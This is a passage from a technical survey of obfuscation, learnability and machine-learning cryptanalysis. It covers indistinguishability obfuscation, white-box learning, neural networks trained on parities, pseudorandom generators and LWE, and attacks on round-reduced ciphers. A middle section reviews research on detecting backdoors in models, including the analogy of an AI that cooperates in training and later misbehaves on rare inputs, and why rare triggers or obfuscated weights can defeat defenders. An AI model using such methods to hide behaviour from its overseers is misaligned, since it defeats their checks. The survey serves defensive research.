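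The paper also gives a stronger version, assuming that one-way functions exist, by constructing programs whose entire source code can be reconstructed from any program with the same behaviour, in roughly the square of that program's running time. The result still holds if the obfuscator has unlimited time or is allowed to make occasional mistakes. There are even encryption schemes that are secure against queries, yet anyone can compute the key from any program that encrypts with it.

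All these programs are designed to reveal their secrets when run on their own code. The theorem rules out a universal obfuscator, but it doesn't show that any particular ordinary program must leak its secret. Restricting the obfuscator to simple programs wouldn't help, since the counterexample is about as complex as a pseudorandom function. Barak and colleagues therefore proposed weaker definitions, including the one that most later research uses.

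### Hiding which of two equivalent programs was the original

*Indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO, prevents any efficient algorithm from identifying which of two circuits was obfuscated, provided that the circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input. For example, one circuit might compute (a + b)(a − b) and another a² − b². If the author pads them to the same size and obfuscates one, a reader can't work out which formula the author used.

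iO does not guarantee that the obfuscated program hides any particular fact. An obfuscator with unlimited time could replace every circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size and behaviour. Equivalent circuits would then produce identical texts, which meets the definition perfectly, but the text might be easy to read. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could do this, so iO would exist even though every keyed rule would be learnable. Therefore, iO alone does not make anything hard to learn.

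Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is guaranteed to hide whatever any other obfuscation method could hide. Suppose some method turns a program P into an equivalent program Q that conceals a secret. The owner can pad P to the size of Q and apply iO. Nobody can distinguish the result from iO applied to Q, which anyone holding Q could compute themselves. The obfuscated P therefore reveals no more than Q does.

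Combined with one-way functions, iO can hide specific secrets. For example, the code of a login check that stores f(password) reveals that some password exists. Suppose f is a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256. If we replace the stored value with a truly random string, no efficient reader can notice the difference. With probability at least 1 − 2^−128, no input produces the random string, so the check now behaves like a program that always refuses. By the definition of iO, the obfuscated versions of these two programs are indistinguishable, so someone who reads the obfuscated check can't tell whether any password works.

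Obfuscation also bears on whether P ≠ NP is enough to make learning hard. Ilango and Lombardi (2025), in *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity*, explain that if iO exists and satisfiability of logical formulas is hard in the worst case, then one-way functions exist, and therefore so do unlearnable functions. They also proved a sharper version under stronger assumptions, including that solving satisfiability for a circuit with n input bits takes nearly 2^n steps in the worst case. Under these assumptions, an attacker who runs for T steps can invert some families of one-way functions with probability at most about T/2^n, hardly better than guessing inputs at random.

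### What iO depends on, and what it costs

For years, every candidate for iO relied on an assumption invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of these assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction from four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other reasons:

| Assumption | What no efficient algorithm can do |
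|---|---|
| LWE | Distinguish linear equations with small errors from random ones |
| LPN over large fields | Distinguish linear equations from random ones when a few have errors of any size and the rest are exact |
| Local pseudorandom generators | Distinguish n^(1+τ) output bits from coin tosses, when each depends on a fixed number of the n seed bits |
| SXDH | Distinguish g^(xy) from a random element, given g^x and g^y, in either of two groups joined by a map that multiplies hidden exponents once |

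All four must hold against attackers with subexponential running time. The constant τ is greater than zero, so the generator's output must be noticeably longer than its seed.

Earlier work had shown that three of these assumptions, without LPN, would be enough given a generator that computes its output from secret numbers with quadratic formulas. Local generators usually need formulas of higher degree. Jain and colleagues publish the seed of a local generator with each bit masked by a noisy linear equation. The secret of those equations can be used to remove the masks, except where the noise introduced an error. Computing products of the secret's entries in advance reduces the whole calculation to quadratic formulas.

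The errors do little damage because they are rare. In one permitted setting, the secret has 10,000 numbers and only one equation in a hundred contains an error. An output that depends on five seed bits then has about a 5 per cent chance of being affected, and a compact correction can repair the wrong outputs.

A large quantum computer would break SXDH. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates meant to resist quantum attacks, including one that relies on a new variant of LWE. Confidence in any of these assumptions is also provisional for now. *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in deployed cryptography but have not said which algorithms are affected.

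Nobody can yet run iO on a useful program. In 2017, an implementation of an earlier candidate took 23.5 minutes to obfuscate an AND of 32 bits, and the result filled 11.6 gigabytes. A table of the function's output on all 2^32 inputs would fill about 0.54 gigabytes. The table would also be a perfect obfuscation, because it would contain only what queries would reveal.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that constructions from conservative assumptions have estimated running times longer than the lifetime of the universe. He describes a faster scheme, presented in *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), as still infeasible. *Diamond iO* speeds up a former major bottleneck by an estimated factor of at least 2^118. That step now takes less than 10^−31 per cent of the estimated running time, and decryption takes nearly all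 the rest. The speed-up depends on newer and less tested assumptions about lattices.

The roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO*, an Ethereum research project, set a target of obfuscating a program with 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. A full table of such a program's outputs would take up about 2.3 million terabytes, so this would be the first practical case in which iO did something a table could not.

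Another approach, called local mixing, repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different ones that compute the same function. It has no security proof based on the hardness of a standard problem. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) compares it to the design of ciphers, which cryptographers come to trust after years of failed attacks.

### Reading the code that generates the examples

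A learner might have the program that produces the training data instead of a program for the hidden function. Eve was in this position when she made her own examples with a public key, and the key did not give her the decryption rule.

Liu, Mazor and Pass, in *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption*, call this *white-box learning*. The learner receives the code of a sampler, a program that generates labeled inputs. Some small circuit predicts nearly all the labels correctly, and the learner must find a circuit that predicts at least two thirds of new labels correctly. In the noisy version, a prediction only has to be close to the label.

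Public-key encryption exists if and only if this problem is hard, in the worst case on a certain kind of instance, for a learner that can read the sampler's code. If the learner can only draw samples, the same problem is hard if and only if one-way functions exist, which is the condition for private-key cryptography.

The proof turns a hard learning problem into a way for Alice and Bob to agree on a secret over a public channel. Alice picks a random program, runs it for a limited time, and interprets its output as a sampler together with a rule for predicting its labels. She tests the rule on many samples, and replaces the pair with a trivial one if the rule fails. She then sends Bob the sampler. Bob runs it once to get an input and its label, keeps the label secret, and sends Alice the input. Alice applies her rule to the input and, with high probability, gets the same label. Eve, an eavesdropper,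 sees only the sampler and the input, so to guess the label she has to solve the white-box learning problem. Standard methods turn this imperfect agreement into full public-key encryption.

Alice picks her program at random, so she will almost never get an instance that is hard only because someone worked to make it hard. The theorem excludes such instances by requiring the sampler and its solution to be *computationally shallow*, meaning that the shortest fast program that prints them is at most 2 log n bits longer than the shortest program with no time limit. For an instance of 1,000 bits, that is about 20 bits. Liu and colleagues regard shallow instances as the natural ones, because strings that are not shallow are rare and take a long time to find.

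If LWE is hard, white-box learning is hard even for linear functions. The converse is not known to hold, so the hardness of white-box learning may be the weaker assumption. Liu and colleagues leave open whether learning more complicated functions reduces to learning linear ones. If it does, public-key encryption would always need the kind of structure that LWE provides.

Nobody knows whether one-way functions are enough to build public-key encryption. If one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not, then reading the code of the sampler, the program that generates the data, must sometimes make an otherwise infeasible learning problem easy. In that case, an owner who wanted to keep the function secret could reveal it by publishing the sampler.

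### Noticing a change at one random input

Someone who receives a program from an untrusted source may only want to know whether anyone has changed its output on the input they are about to use, which is a narrower goal than learning what the program computes. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, studied this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules.

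The attacker chooses a function f from a known class and a probability distribution over inputs. An input x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must find another function f* in the same class that gives the wrong label on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender must say which pair it received, and can read the whole program, run it on other inputs, and draw more inputs from the distribution.

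The attacker must commit to f before x* is chosen at random, which prevents them from swapping the roles of the original and altered functions. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could pick the function whose single 1 is at x*, and then a second function with its 1 somewhere else. In both cases, the defender would receive a function with a 1 at a random place and an unrelated input, so no defender could do better than random guessing.

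For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's *VC dimension*, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class produce every possible combination of labels. The defender's best probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Detection becomes reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

A defender can't do much better, as the following example shows. Suppose d inputs are equally likely and every combination of labels on them is possible. The attacker labels them at random and then changes the label of x*, which changes the function on a fraction 1/d of the inputs. The altered function is still a random labelling, so the defender can't use it to detect the change.

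When ε is small, the defender can use the suspect program to produce training data. They draw a sample of inputs, label them with the program, and use a learning method to predict the label of the input in question. They repeat this many times with fresh samples and report an alteration if most of the predictions disagree with the program's own label for that input. Few samples contain an altered point, so most of the predictions depend only on the program's normal behaviour.

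Suppose d is 10 and ε is one in a million. The proof uses samples of 200,000 inputs, and each sample has at most a one in five chance of including an altered point. The best general prediction method has an error of at most about 10/200,000, or 0.005 per cent. With 2,000 votes, the defender is wrong in fewer than one in 5,000 games. However, this prediction method takes exponential time.

### Efficient detection is easier than learning

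An efficient PAC learner can replace the exponential prediction method, so any class that has an efficient learner also has an efficient defence. But some classes have an efficient defence and no efficient learner, at least in an idealized model where every program can consult the same enormous table of random bits.

To prove this, Christiano and colleagues use a class of functions that each read their own part of the table. No efficient learner can predict such a function, but any two differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no function close enough to f to substitute for it, so the defender wins by always accepting.

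That win is rather trivial, so the paper adds one exception to each function, written openly in its description. The attacker can now change the label of x* by making it the exception, but the defender only has to check whether the input is the one listed. The class is still unlearnable. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the random table, which would give an example outside the idealized model if one-way functions exist.

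Decision trees are a more natural example. When inputs are uniformly random, a defender can detect alterations by checking how many input bits the tree tests before it reaches a leaf. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−50. If the original tree tests a bits on x* and the altered one tests b, the two trees disagree on every input that matches x* on all those bits. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, and this share can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 50.

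A random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in a small tree. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, the chance that it tests 25 or more bits of the input is at most 1,000 × 2^−25, or about 3 in 100,000. The original tree therefore almost certainly tests fewer than 25 bits on x*, so the altered one must test more than 25. The defender reports an alteration if the tree tests 25 or more bits on x*. This check takes no longer than running the tree once, and far less time than learning it.

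The paper calls this a *mechanistic* defence because it examines how the program reaches its answer instead of comparing its outputs on many inputs. Extending the idea to formulas is harder. A defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of values on the input in question. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. Its output differs from that of a simple formula on just one input, but each of its gates receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time.

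### Where efficient detection fails

If indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing for polynomial-size circuits in general. This holds even if the attacker changes the output on only one of the 2^n inputs. The argument uses a pseudorandom function whose value at one input stays hidden from someone who can compute it everywhere else. Obfuscation hides which input this is. A defender who detected the changed output could then distinguish the hidden value from a random bit, which should be impossible.

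A defender with unlimited computation would win easily. Circuits with descriptions of a million bits have a VC dimension d of at most a million. If a circuit takes 128 input bits and its output is altered on a single input, the fraction ε of inputs affected is 2^−128, so dε is at most about 3 × 10^−33. The program's text therefore contains enough evidence of the change, but extracting it takes too much computation.

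Efficient defence thus lies between efficient learning and obfuscation. Researchers don't know exactly which classes of functions have an efficient defence. Kearns and Valiant's result suggests that Boolean formulas have no efficient learner, but Christiano and colleagues leave open whether they have an efficient defence.

Other work changes what the defender must do or what the attacker controls. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), the defender can only query the suspect function, and tries to produce a clean replacement or a trustworthy label for one input. This is worthwhile only if it uses fewer resources than learning from new random examples. For arbitrary distributions, it saves at most a constant factor, so the paper concentrates on well-behaved distributions. It gives efficient methods for functions close to linear or to low-degree polynomials.

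*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lets the attacker choose the inputs, which makes the defender's task harder in this respect. It reaches a similar conclusion by other means. A defence exists for every task with bounded VC dimension if computing time doesn't matter, but cryptography allows an attack that efficient defenders can't stop.

The Alignment Research Center was interested in altered functions as an analogy for an AI model that cooperates during training and later behaves differently on rare inputs. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, since nobody selects the AI model's rare input at random. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof, although trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also suggest that records of the training process could give a defender the missing information.

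*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a similar result for rules that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training makes a model follow a hidden rule, the training procedure has learned that rule from the examples, so a rule that is too hard to learn can't enter the model this way. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule to the same accuracy.

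Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the hidden rule depended on one secret position in the input, training the model to follow the rule and reconstructing the rule became possible together. When the rule was based on a variant of learning with errors (LWE), neither did better than chance.

The cryptographic barrier can still arise if someone writes a function directly into a model's weights. Even when the model learned the rule from labels, the defender needs representative examples of the inputs that trigger it. White-box access alone does not provide these examples, and an attacker can make them hard to find by choosing rare triggers.

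## Experiments with neural networks trained on pseudorandom and encrypted data

Theory leaves open whether an ordinary network can find a hidden parity by gradient descent. Researchers have tested this by training networks on parities, and have run similar experiments on random number generators, LWE equations and weakened ciphers. In each case they chose the secret, so they could check how much of it the network had found.

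### Parities of a few bits

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), several standard kinds of neural network learned parities of k hidden bits out of n from random examples. For most of each run, the predictions were no better than chance, and then the error dropped abruptly. On small problems, the number of steps before the drop grew like a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. On larger problems, the exponent was higher.

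The weights were changing throughout the flat stretch in a way that favoured the secret bits, although a network that searched blindly until it found the secret would produce the same curve. For example, a neuron might have equal weights on 101 bits, each +1 or −1, and be active when most of the bits are +1. Gradient descent changes its weight on a bit in proportion to the average of that bit times the label, counting only the examples on which the neuron is active. If the secret parity has four bits, this average is about 0.0004 in size for each secret bit and about 0.00001 for every other bit. The weights on the secret bits therefore change faster than the rest, but still very slowly. It takes about three million examples for the sampling error to shrink to the size of the average for a secret bit, and about three billion if the parity has six bits.

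*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) states that learners that use only averages need at least about n^(k−1) examples to learn a parity of k secret bits out of n. Researchers conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need that many training steps too, which would be 10,000 steps for three secret bits out of 100 and 10^18 for ten. Hints help, as intermediate steps do in theory. If the learner sees one of three secret bits, the problem becomes a two-bit parity, and the number of examples needed is only about proportional to n.

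Neural networks learn parities about as well as any other known method when some labels are wrong, but far worse than Gaussian elimination when all the labels are right. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm learns a noisy parity of k out of n bits in a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k, when k is small compared with n.

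Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied what can make up for a shortage of examples. They found that model size, data, training steps and luck can each help a network succeed, and that more of one reduces the need for the others. A wide network helps because it runs many searches at once. If each neuron starts out connected to ten random bits out of 100, the chance that those ten include all three secret bits is about one in 1,350, so a layer of 10,000 neurons will contain about seven with a head start.

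Adding neurons helps only if they behave differently from the existing ones. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) formalizes this by counting only neurons with distinct activity, and proves that the minimum count rises with the number of possible sets of secret bits. If ten of 100 bits are secret, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 such sets.

### What a network learned about a simple number generator

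A *linear congruential generator* computes each number from the one before by the rule

next = (a × last + c) modulo m.

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a first number of 1, the generator produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then repeats. Generators of this kind are fast but unsuitable for encryption.

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences from linear congruential generators, which compute each number from the previous one, x, as (ax + c) mod m. A transformer is the kind of network behind language models, and it predicts the next item in a sequence from all the earlier ones. The network trained on many values of a and c and was tested on new ones, so it had to work out each rule from the earlier numbers in the sequence.

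With the modulus fixed, a two-layer network trained on 1,024 values each of a and c reached 100 per cent accuracy for moduli up to 2^32. The number of terms it had to see before it could predict accurately grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 65,536 times larger needed about 16 times as many terms. Moduli absent from the training data were harder. A six-layer network handled some of these, up to 2^16, though 60 per cent accuracy counted as success in this test.

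The researchers also worked out how the networks made their predictions. When the modulus is a power of two, the low binary digits of the sequence repeat quickly. In the example above, the last digit alternates, the last two digits repeat every four terms, and the last three repeat every eight. Numbers eight places apart, such as 1 and 9 or 11 and 3, therefore differ only in their first binary digit. In a one-layer network trained on m = 2,048, each prediction depended most on the furthest available number that was 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two places back. That number supplied the low digits, and weaker links to other numbers supplied the high ones. When the researchers cut every link except the strongest, the network still got the low digits right but not the high ones. Its accuracy also jumped each time the length of the visible sequence reached another power of two.

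For moduli not seen in training, one component of the network identified the largest number so far in the sequence, which is a reasonable first estimate of the modulus. When the researchers replaced this component's output with its output for a sequence with modulus 1,024, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024, although the true modulus was 2,048.

So the network had learned a method rather than just memorizing sequences, but the method uses more terms than necessary. Subtracting neighbouring terms removes c, so anyone who knows the modulus can find a from three terms. In the example, the differences between 1, 8 and 11 are 7 and 3, so 7a = 3 modulo 16, which gives a = 5. This always works when the modulus is a power of two and the generator passes through every value before repeating, because neighbouring terms then differ by an odd number. Three terms are still enough at 2^32,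 whereas the network needs more terms as the modulus grows.

### Disguising the generator's output

*Permuted congruential generators* use the same rule but hide its result. One of them is the default generator in NumPy, a standard library for scientific computing. A 16-bit version adds the top eight bits of its hidden number to the bottom eight, bit by bit, modulo 2. It then rotates the resulting eight bits by an amount that depends on the top three bits of the hidden number, and outputs them. The subtraction trick no longer works because the observer never sees the hidden number.

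Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on these outputs. For the largest modulus, 2^22, the network had 52 million parameters, and the training data contained 5.4 billion numbers from sequences with about four million combinations of a and c. The final stage of training took about 12 hours on two graphics processors. On new values of a and c, the networks did well:

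| Modulus | Outputs the network had seen | Accuracy on the next output | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^18 | 512 | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| 2^20 | 640 | 97.0% | 0.1% |
| 2^22 | 1,279 | 92.6% | 0.05% |

Even when a plain congruential generator with modulus 2^16 revealed only the top bit of each number, a network predicted the 256th bit correctly 95 per cent of the time.

Training was much more fragile than these figures suggest. Starting from random weights, a network trained on modulus 2^20 reached only 4 per cent accuracy in the 75,000 steps allowed. Tao and Barkeshli got past this by starting from a network already trained on 2^18 and initially drawing 1 per cent of the data from the smaller generator. They then used the 2^20 network as the starting point for 2^22. The network groups outputs by how many zeros and how many separate runs of zeros they contain, which don't change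 when the bits rotate. This representation is part of what carries over between moduli. How the network gets from it to a prediction is still mostly unknown.

To reach 90 per cent accuracy, a network needed about ½√m outputs, where m is the generator's modulus. This is 128 outputs for a modulus of 2^16 and 1,024 for 2^22. NumPy's generator has a modulus of 2^128. If the rule held that far, a network would need 2^63 outputs, which would fill about 74 million terabytes at eight bytes each. This is a very long extrapolation, because the rule comes from moduli between 2^14 and 2^22. It also leaves out the compute needed for training, which would become prohibitive before the amount of data did.

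Charles Bouillaguet, Florette Martinez and Julia Sauvage showed in 2020 that a conventional attack can recover the full-size generator's hidden state from 64 outputs in at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. Tao and Barkeshli describe their task as beyond published attacks because this attack requires the multiplier a, which their network does not need, but the multiplier is usually public. The generators in Tao and Barkeshli's experiments are also tiny. One with 22 bits of state repeats after about four million outputs, while this family needs up to 49 bits to pass BigCrush, a demanding set of tests for randomness.

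### A doubtful result on the Mersenne Twister

The Mersenne Twister is another widely used generator, with a hidden state of 19,937 bits. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) reports that a transformer simulated it with near-perfect accuracy, but this accuracy was measured on the training data. The training set was 256 eight-bit numbers in one case and 4,096 numbers of 12 or 16 bits in the others. A network with the paper's settings has about 124 million parameters, so it can memorize a list of that length.

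They also report predicting 8-bit and 12-bit numbers with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy. They give the ratio of training data to test data but not the amounts, and they don't say whether the test numbers came from a different starting state. These omissions matter because the generator's first 624 outputs come from 624 separate parts of its state. If the state is random, the first 256 outputs give no information about the next one, and any learner trained on those alone should be right about once in 256 tries. Until someone repeats the test with fresh starting states, the result is weak evidence that networks can predict this generator.

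The Mersenne Twister is easy to break because every bit of its output is the parity of some bits of its state. An observer who sees eight bits of each output can collect enough equations from about 2,500 outputs and solve them for the state by Gaussian elimination.

### Learned attacks on LWE

Encryption based on learning with errors (LWE), unlike these generators, was designed to withstand an attacker. In 2022 Emily Wenger and colleagues published SALSA, the first attack on LWE that used a trained network. They trained a transformer on two million equations with the same secret, using the coefficients as the input and the noisy right-hand side as the label.

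If the network learns to predict the right-hand side even roughly, an attacker can query it to recover the secret. Suppose every entry of the secret is 0 or 1. The attacker adds half the modulus to one coefficient and compares the network's predictions before and after the change. The correct answer shifts by half the modulus if the secret has a 1 in that position and stays the same if it has a 0. This is the paired-query trick for noisy parities, except that the attacker queries the trained network instead of the owner of the secret.

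SALSA recovered secrets with up to 128 entries, only three of which were ones. There are just 341,376 such secrets of length 128, so trying them all would have been quicker. The attack also needed millions of equations from a single key, which no real attacker could expect to collect.

The next version, PICANTE, dealt with the second problem and greatly improved the results by processing the equations first. Starting from 4n intercepted equations for a secret with n entries, the attacker repeatedly picks a subset and looks for whole-number combinations that produce equations with small coefficients. For example, subtracting an equation with coefficients (11, 10) from one with (12, 9) leaves (1, −1). The new equation has the same secret but usually a larger error. Finding good combinations among hundreds of equations is a lattice problem, which the attacker tackles with BKZ, a stronger relative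 of the LLL algorithm. Because there are so many subsets, a few thousand equations can yield millions of new ones.

Small coefficients help because they keep the sum of the products of coefficients and secret entries from wrapping around the modulus as often. If that sum is less than the modulus, the right-hand side is an ordinary sum plus an error, which is easy to fit. Once the sum passes the modulus, it wraps around and the simple relationship is lost. Networks perform worse as the number of possible wraps increases.

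### Cruel bits

Niklas Nolte and colleagues noticed in 2024 that lattice reduction leaves the coefficients in the first positions about as large as before and shrinks the rest. They called the secret bits in those first positions *cruel* and the others *cool*. In the papers on these attacks, a secret with "three cruel bits" has three ones among the cruel positions. An attacker who finds the cruel bits can subtract their contribution and recover the cool bits by regression, because the cool bits' small coefficients rarely cause wrapping.

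The network therefore has to learn a modular sum with one large term for each cruel bit. With a modulus of 2, this would be a noisy parity. For several years, no network got beyond three cruel bits. In April 2026, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues reached eight in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*.

Most of the improvement came from using more data and showing the network each example several times. The effect appeared in experiments on equations without any lattice reduction, using secrets with 64 entries. When the secret had six ones and the equations had noise, the network succeeded only with 50 million examples, each shown 20 times. It never succeeded on six ones when it saw each example once. The rest of the improvement came from a better method for the cool bits, which finds the one that is most clearly zero, removes it, and repeats, rather than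 estimating them all together.

Alfarano and colleagues tried networks with 4 to 12 layers and up to four times the original width, but the larger networks did not reduce the number of guesses needed to find the cruel bits. Training one network took about five days on a single graphics processor. The lattice reduction took far more computation, about 42 million processor hours.

The results depend heavily on the size of the modulus, because a larger modulus gives lattice reduction more room to work:

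| Entries in the secret | Modulus | Cruel positions | Most ones recovered by earlier networks | Most ones recovered by Alfarano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 bits | 143 | 8 | 14 |
| 256 | 20 bits | 34 | 33 | 70 |
| 512 | 28 bits | 224 | not reported | 12 |
| 512 | 41 bits | 46 | 63 | 75 |

These are the best cases. A secret with 70 ones among its 256 entries has about nine of them in the 34 cruel positions on average, and the attack recovers only those secrets with eight or fewer there, which Alfarano and colleagues estimate to be 38 per cent. For secrets with 33 ones the figure is 98 per cent, up from 33 per cent for the earlier attack VERDE.

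All this depends on the secrets being sparse. Designers of *homomorphic encryption*, which allows computation on encrypted data, like to use sparse secrets because they make it faster. Secrets are denser in standard encryption such as Kyber, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardized in 2024. *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Kyber in which secret entries range from −3 to 3 and about 69 per cent are not zero.

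*TAPAS* provides five public collections of reduced equations so that other researchers don't have to run lattice reduction themselves. The largest contains 400 million equations and took 40 million processor hours to make. One collection uses secrets with 512 entries and a 12-bit modulus, about the size of the smallest version of Kyber. Lattice reduction leaves 411 of those entries cruel. In secrets as dense as Kyber's, about 280 of the cruel entries would be nonzero, compared with the record of eight. On this collection, a network recovered secrets with at most six ones.

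### Are the networks doing the hard part?

Lattice reduction removes most of the difficulty of finding the secret before training starts. Alfarano and colleagues point out that brute force would take 10^22 attempts to find a secret with 14 ones among 256 entries, and 10^91 to find one with 75 ones among 512. But with 34 cruel positions left after lattice reduction, there are only about 18 million ways to place eight ones. The network narrows these to at most 15,000 guesses per round of training, which is useful but a much smaller reduction than the brute-force figures suggest.

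Nolte and colleagues had already used this observation to build an attack without a neural network. It tries every arrangement of the cruel bits and then recovers the cool bits. For the 512-entry secrets in the table, it recovers 12 ones with the 28-bit modulus, the same as the 2026 network, and 60 with the 41-bit modulus, where the network reaches 75. The unreduced experiment also calls for caution, because the network processed a billion examples to find the right one of about 75 million ways to place six ones among 64 entries.

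*NoMod* (Bassotto, Franch and colleagues, 2025) replaced the transformer with a form of linear regression that gives little weight to outliers. After reducing the equations, it ignored the modulus and treated every equation that had wrapped around as an outlier. The regression's coefficients then gave the secret directly. On secrets with 350 entries and a 32-bit modulus, this recovered 175 ones in 17.5 hours, compared with 60 in 307 hours for PICANTE. Results against VERDE were mixed. In the hardest of the four comparisons, VERDE recovered 36 ones and *NoMod* 28, although VERDE used far more computing power to prepare its data.

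*NoMod* also shows how quickly such attacks weaken as the secret gets longer. In one family of tests based on Kyber, it recovered ordinary dense secrets with 120 entries in seven hours. With 256 entries, it could only recover secrets with at most six nonzero entries. In a setting with 512 entries, the limit was again six, whereas a real secret would have more than 300.

For the 350-entry problem, Bassotto and colleagues list an estimate of about 2^42 operations for a standard lattice attack, which is little more than an hour's work at a billion operations per second. By that measure, the networks have mostly been solving instances that were already weak. For the 512-entry Kyber setting the estimate is 2^106, but this is for an attack that makes no guesses about where the zeros are. Trying every secret with six non-zero entries would take only about 10^17 guesses, or 2^57, so the lattice estimate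 makes the success of *NoMod* look more impressive than it is.

Saxena and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which machine-learning attacks matched or beat classical ones in actual runs, with sparse secrets and realistic sizes of n and q. These attacks are therefore competitive on a weakened form of LWE, and designers who want sparse secrets should take them seriously. The attacks are not close to breaking Kyber, which uses dense secrets.

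### Ciphers with some of the rounds removed

A block cipher scrambles a message by repeating a simple step, called a round, many times. Cryptanalysts usually start by attacking a version with fewer rounds. Aron Gohr took this approach in *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 Using Deep Learning* (2019). Speck32/64 is a small cipher with 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds.

Gohr encrypted pairs of messages that always differed in the same way, and trained a network on ten million pairs to distinguish the resulting ciphertext pairs from random ones. The network was right 93 per cent of the time after five rounds of encryption, 79 per cent after six, 62 per cent after seven and 51 per cent after eight, where guessing gives 50. A conventional test that uses the exact probabilities of all possible differences between the two ciphertexts scored 91, 76, 59 and 51 per cent. The network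 had used information in the ciphertexts that their differences do not contain.

An attacker can use such a distinguisher to find the key. They guess the part of the key used in the last round, undo that round, and check whether the result looks less random. Gohr used this method to reduce the work of breaking 11 rounds to about 2^38 steps, a clear improvement on earlier attacks.

*A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, 2021) found that Gohr's network relied on patterns in the differences one and two rounds before the end, and used this finding to build a test without a neural network that was about as accurate and as fast. *Enhancing Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) extended the attack to 13 rounds, mainly by improving a conventional part of it, the choice of messages to encrypt. The network helped people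 find a weakness that they could then describe and exploit by ordinary means, but its advantage over guessing had nearly vanished by the eighth of the cipher's 22 rounds.

### When training fails

Even when training reliably fails, that doesn't show the problem is hard. Parities are the clearest example. *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* argues that networks trained by gradient descent cannot learn them, although an undergraduate could work out a polynomial-time algorithm in a few hours. A network with hand-picked weights could run that algorithm, but gradient descent doesn't find such weights.

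*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) explains why a proof that learning fails must refer to a particular training method and a particular kind of network. If the target is one fixed function, some algorithm always learns it, namely the one that outputs that function whatever the data. The paper covers networks with one hidden layer.

A network's failure to learn is weak evidence of security, because small changes to the training method have often led to success. Gohr's network learned nothing about eight rounds of Speck when he trained it directly, and he succeeded only by training it in stages. Transformers usually fail to learn multiplication modulo 67 when they see many examples once each, but François Charton and Julia Kempe got them to 100 per cent accuracy by repeating a smaller set. Repeating examples also overcame the apparent limit of three cruel bits.

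A series of failures at increasing sizes is more informative, because it shows how fast the resources needed by that method grow. The growth in steps for sparse parities and the square-root law for permuted generators are both examples, and an obfuscator can use them to estimate the resources needed to repeat the attack on a larger secret. Neither result gives any protection against elimination or the attack that needs 64 outputs.

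A single run can't even show that the chosen method fails unless someone knows how long learning should take. After a hundred million examples, the network learning a six-bit parity on 101 bits would still be guessing, so its accuracy would be no better than that of a network trained on coin tosses.

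## Obfuscation used in practice, and how much learners recovered

People often disguise data with methods that look hard to undo but have no reduction from a hard problem and usually no long record of failed attacks. Learners have recovered a great deal from several of these schemes, mostly by using structure that the disguise left in place.

### Training images mixed together

Suppose a hospital wants an outside company to train a network on its scans without seeing them. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed publishing disguised images that a network can still learn from, and the scheme won second place in that year's Bell Labs Prize. In its strongest version, each published image blends two private images, x₁ and x₂, with four public ones, p₁ to p₄:

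published image = s ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + λ₄p₂ + λ₅p₃ + λ₆p₄).

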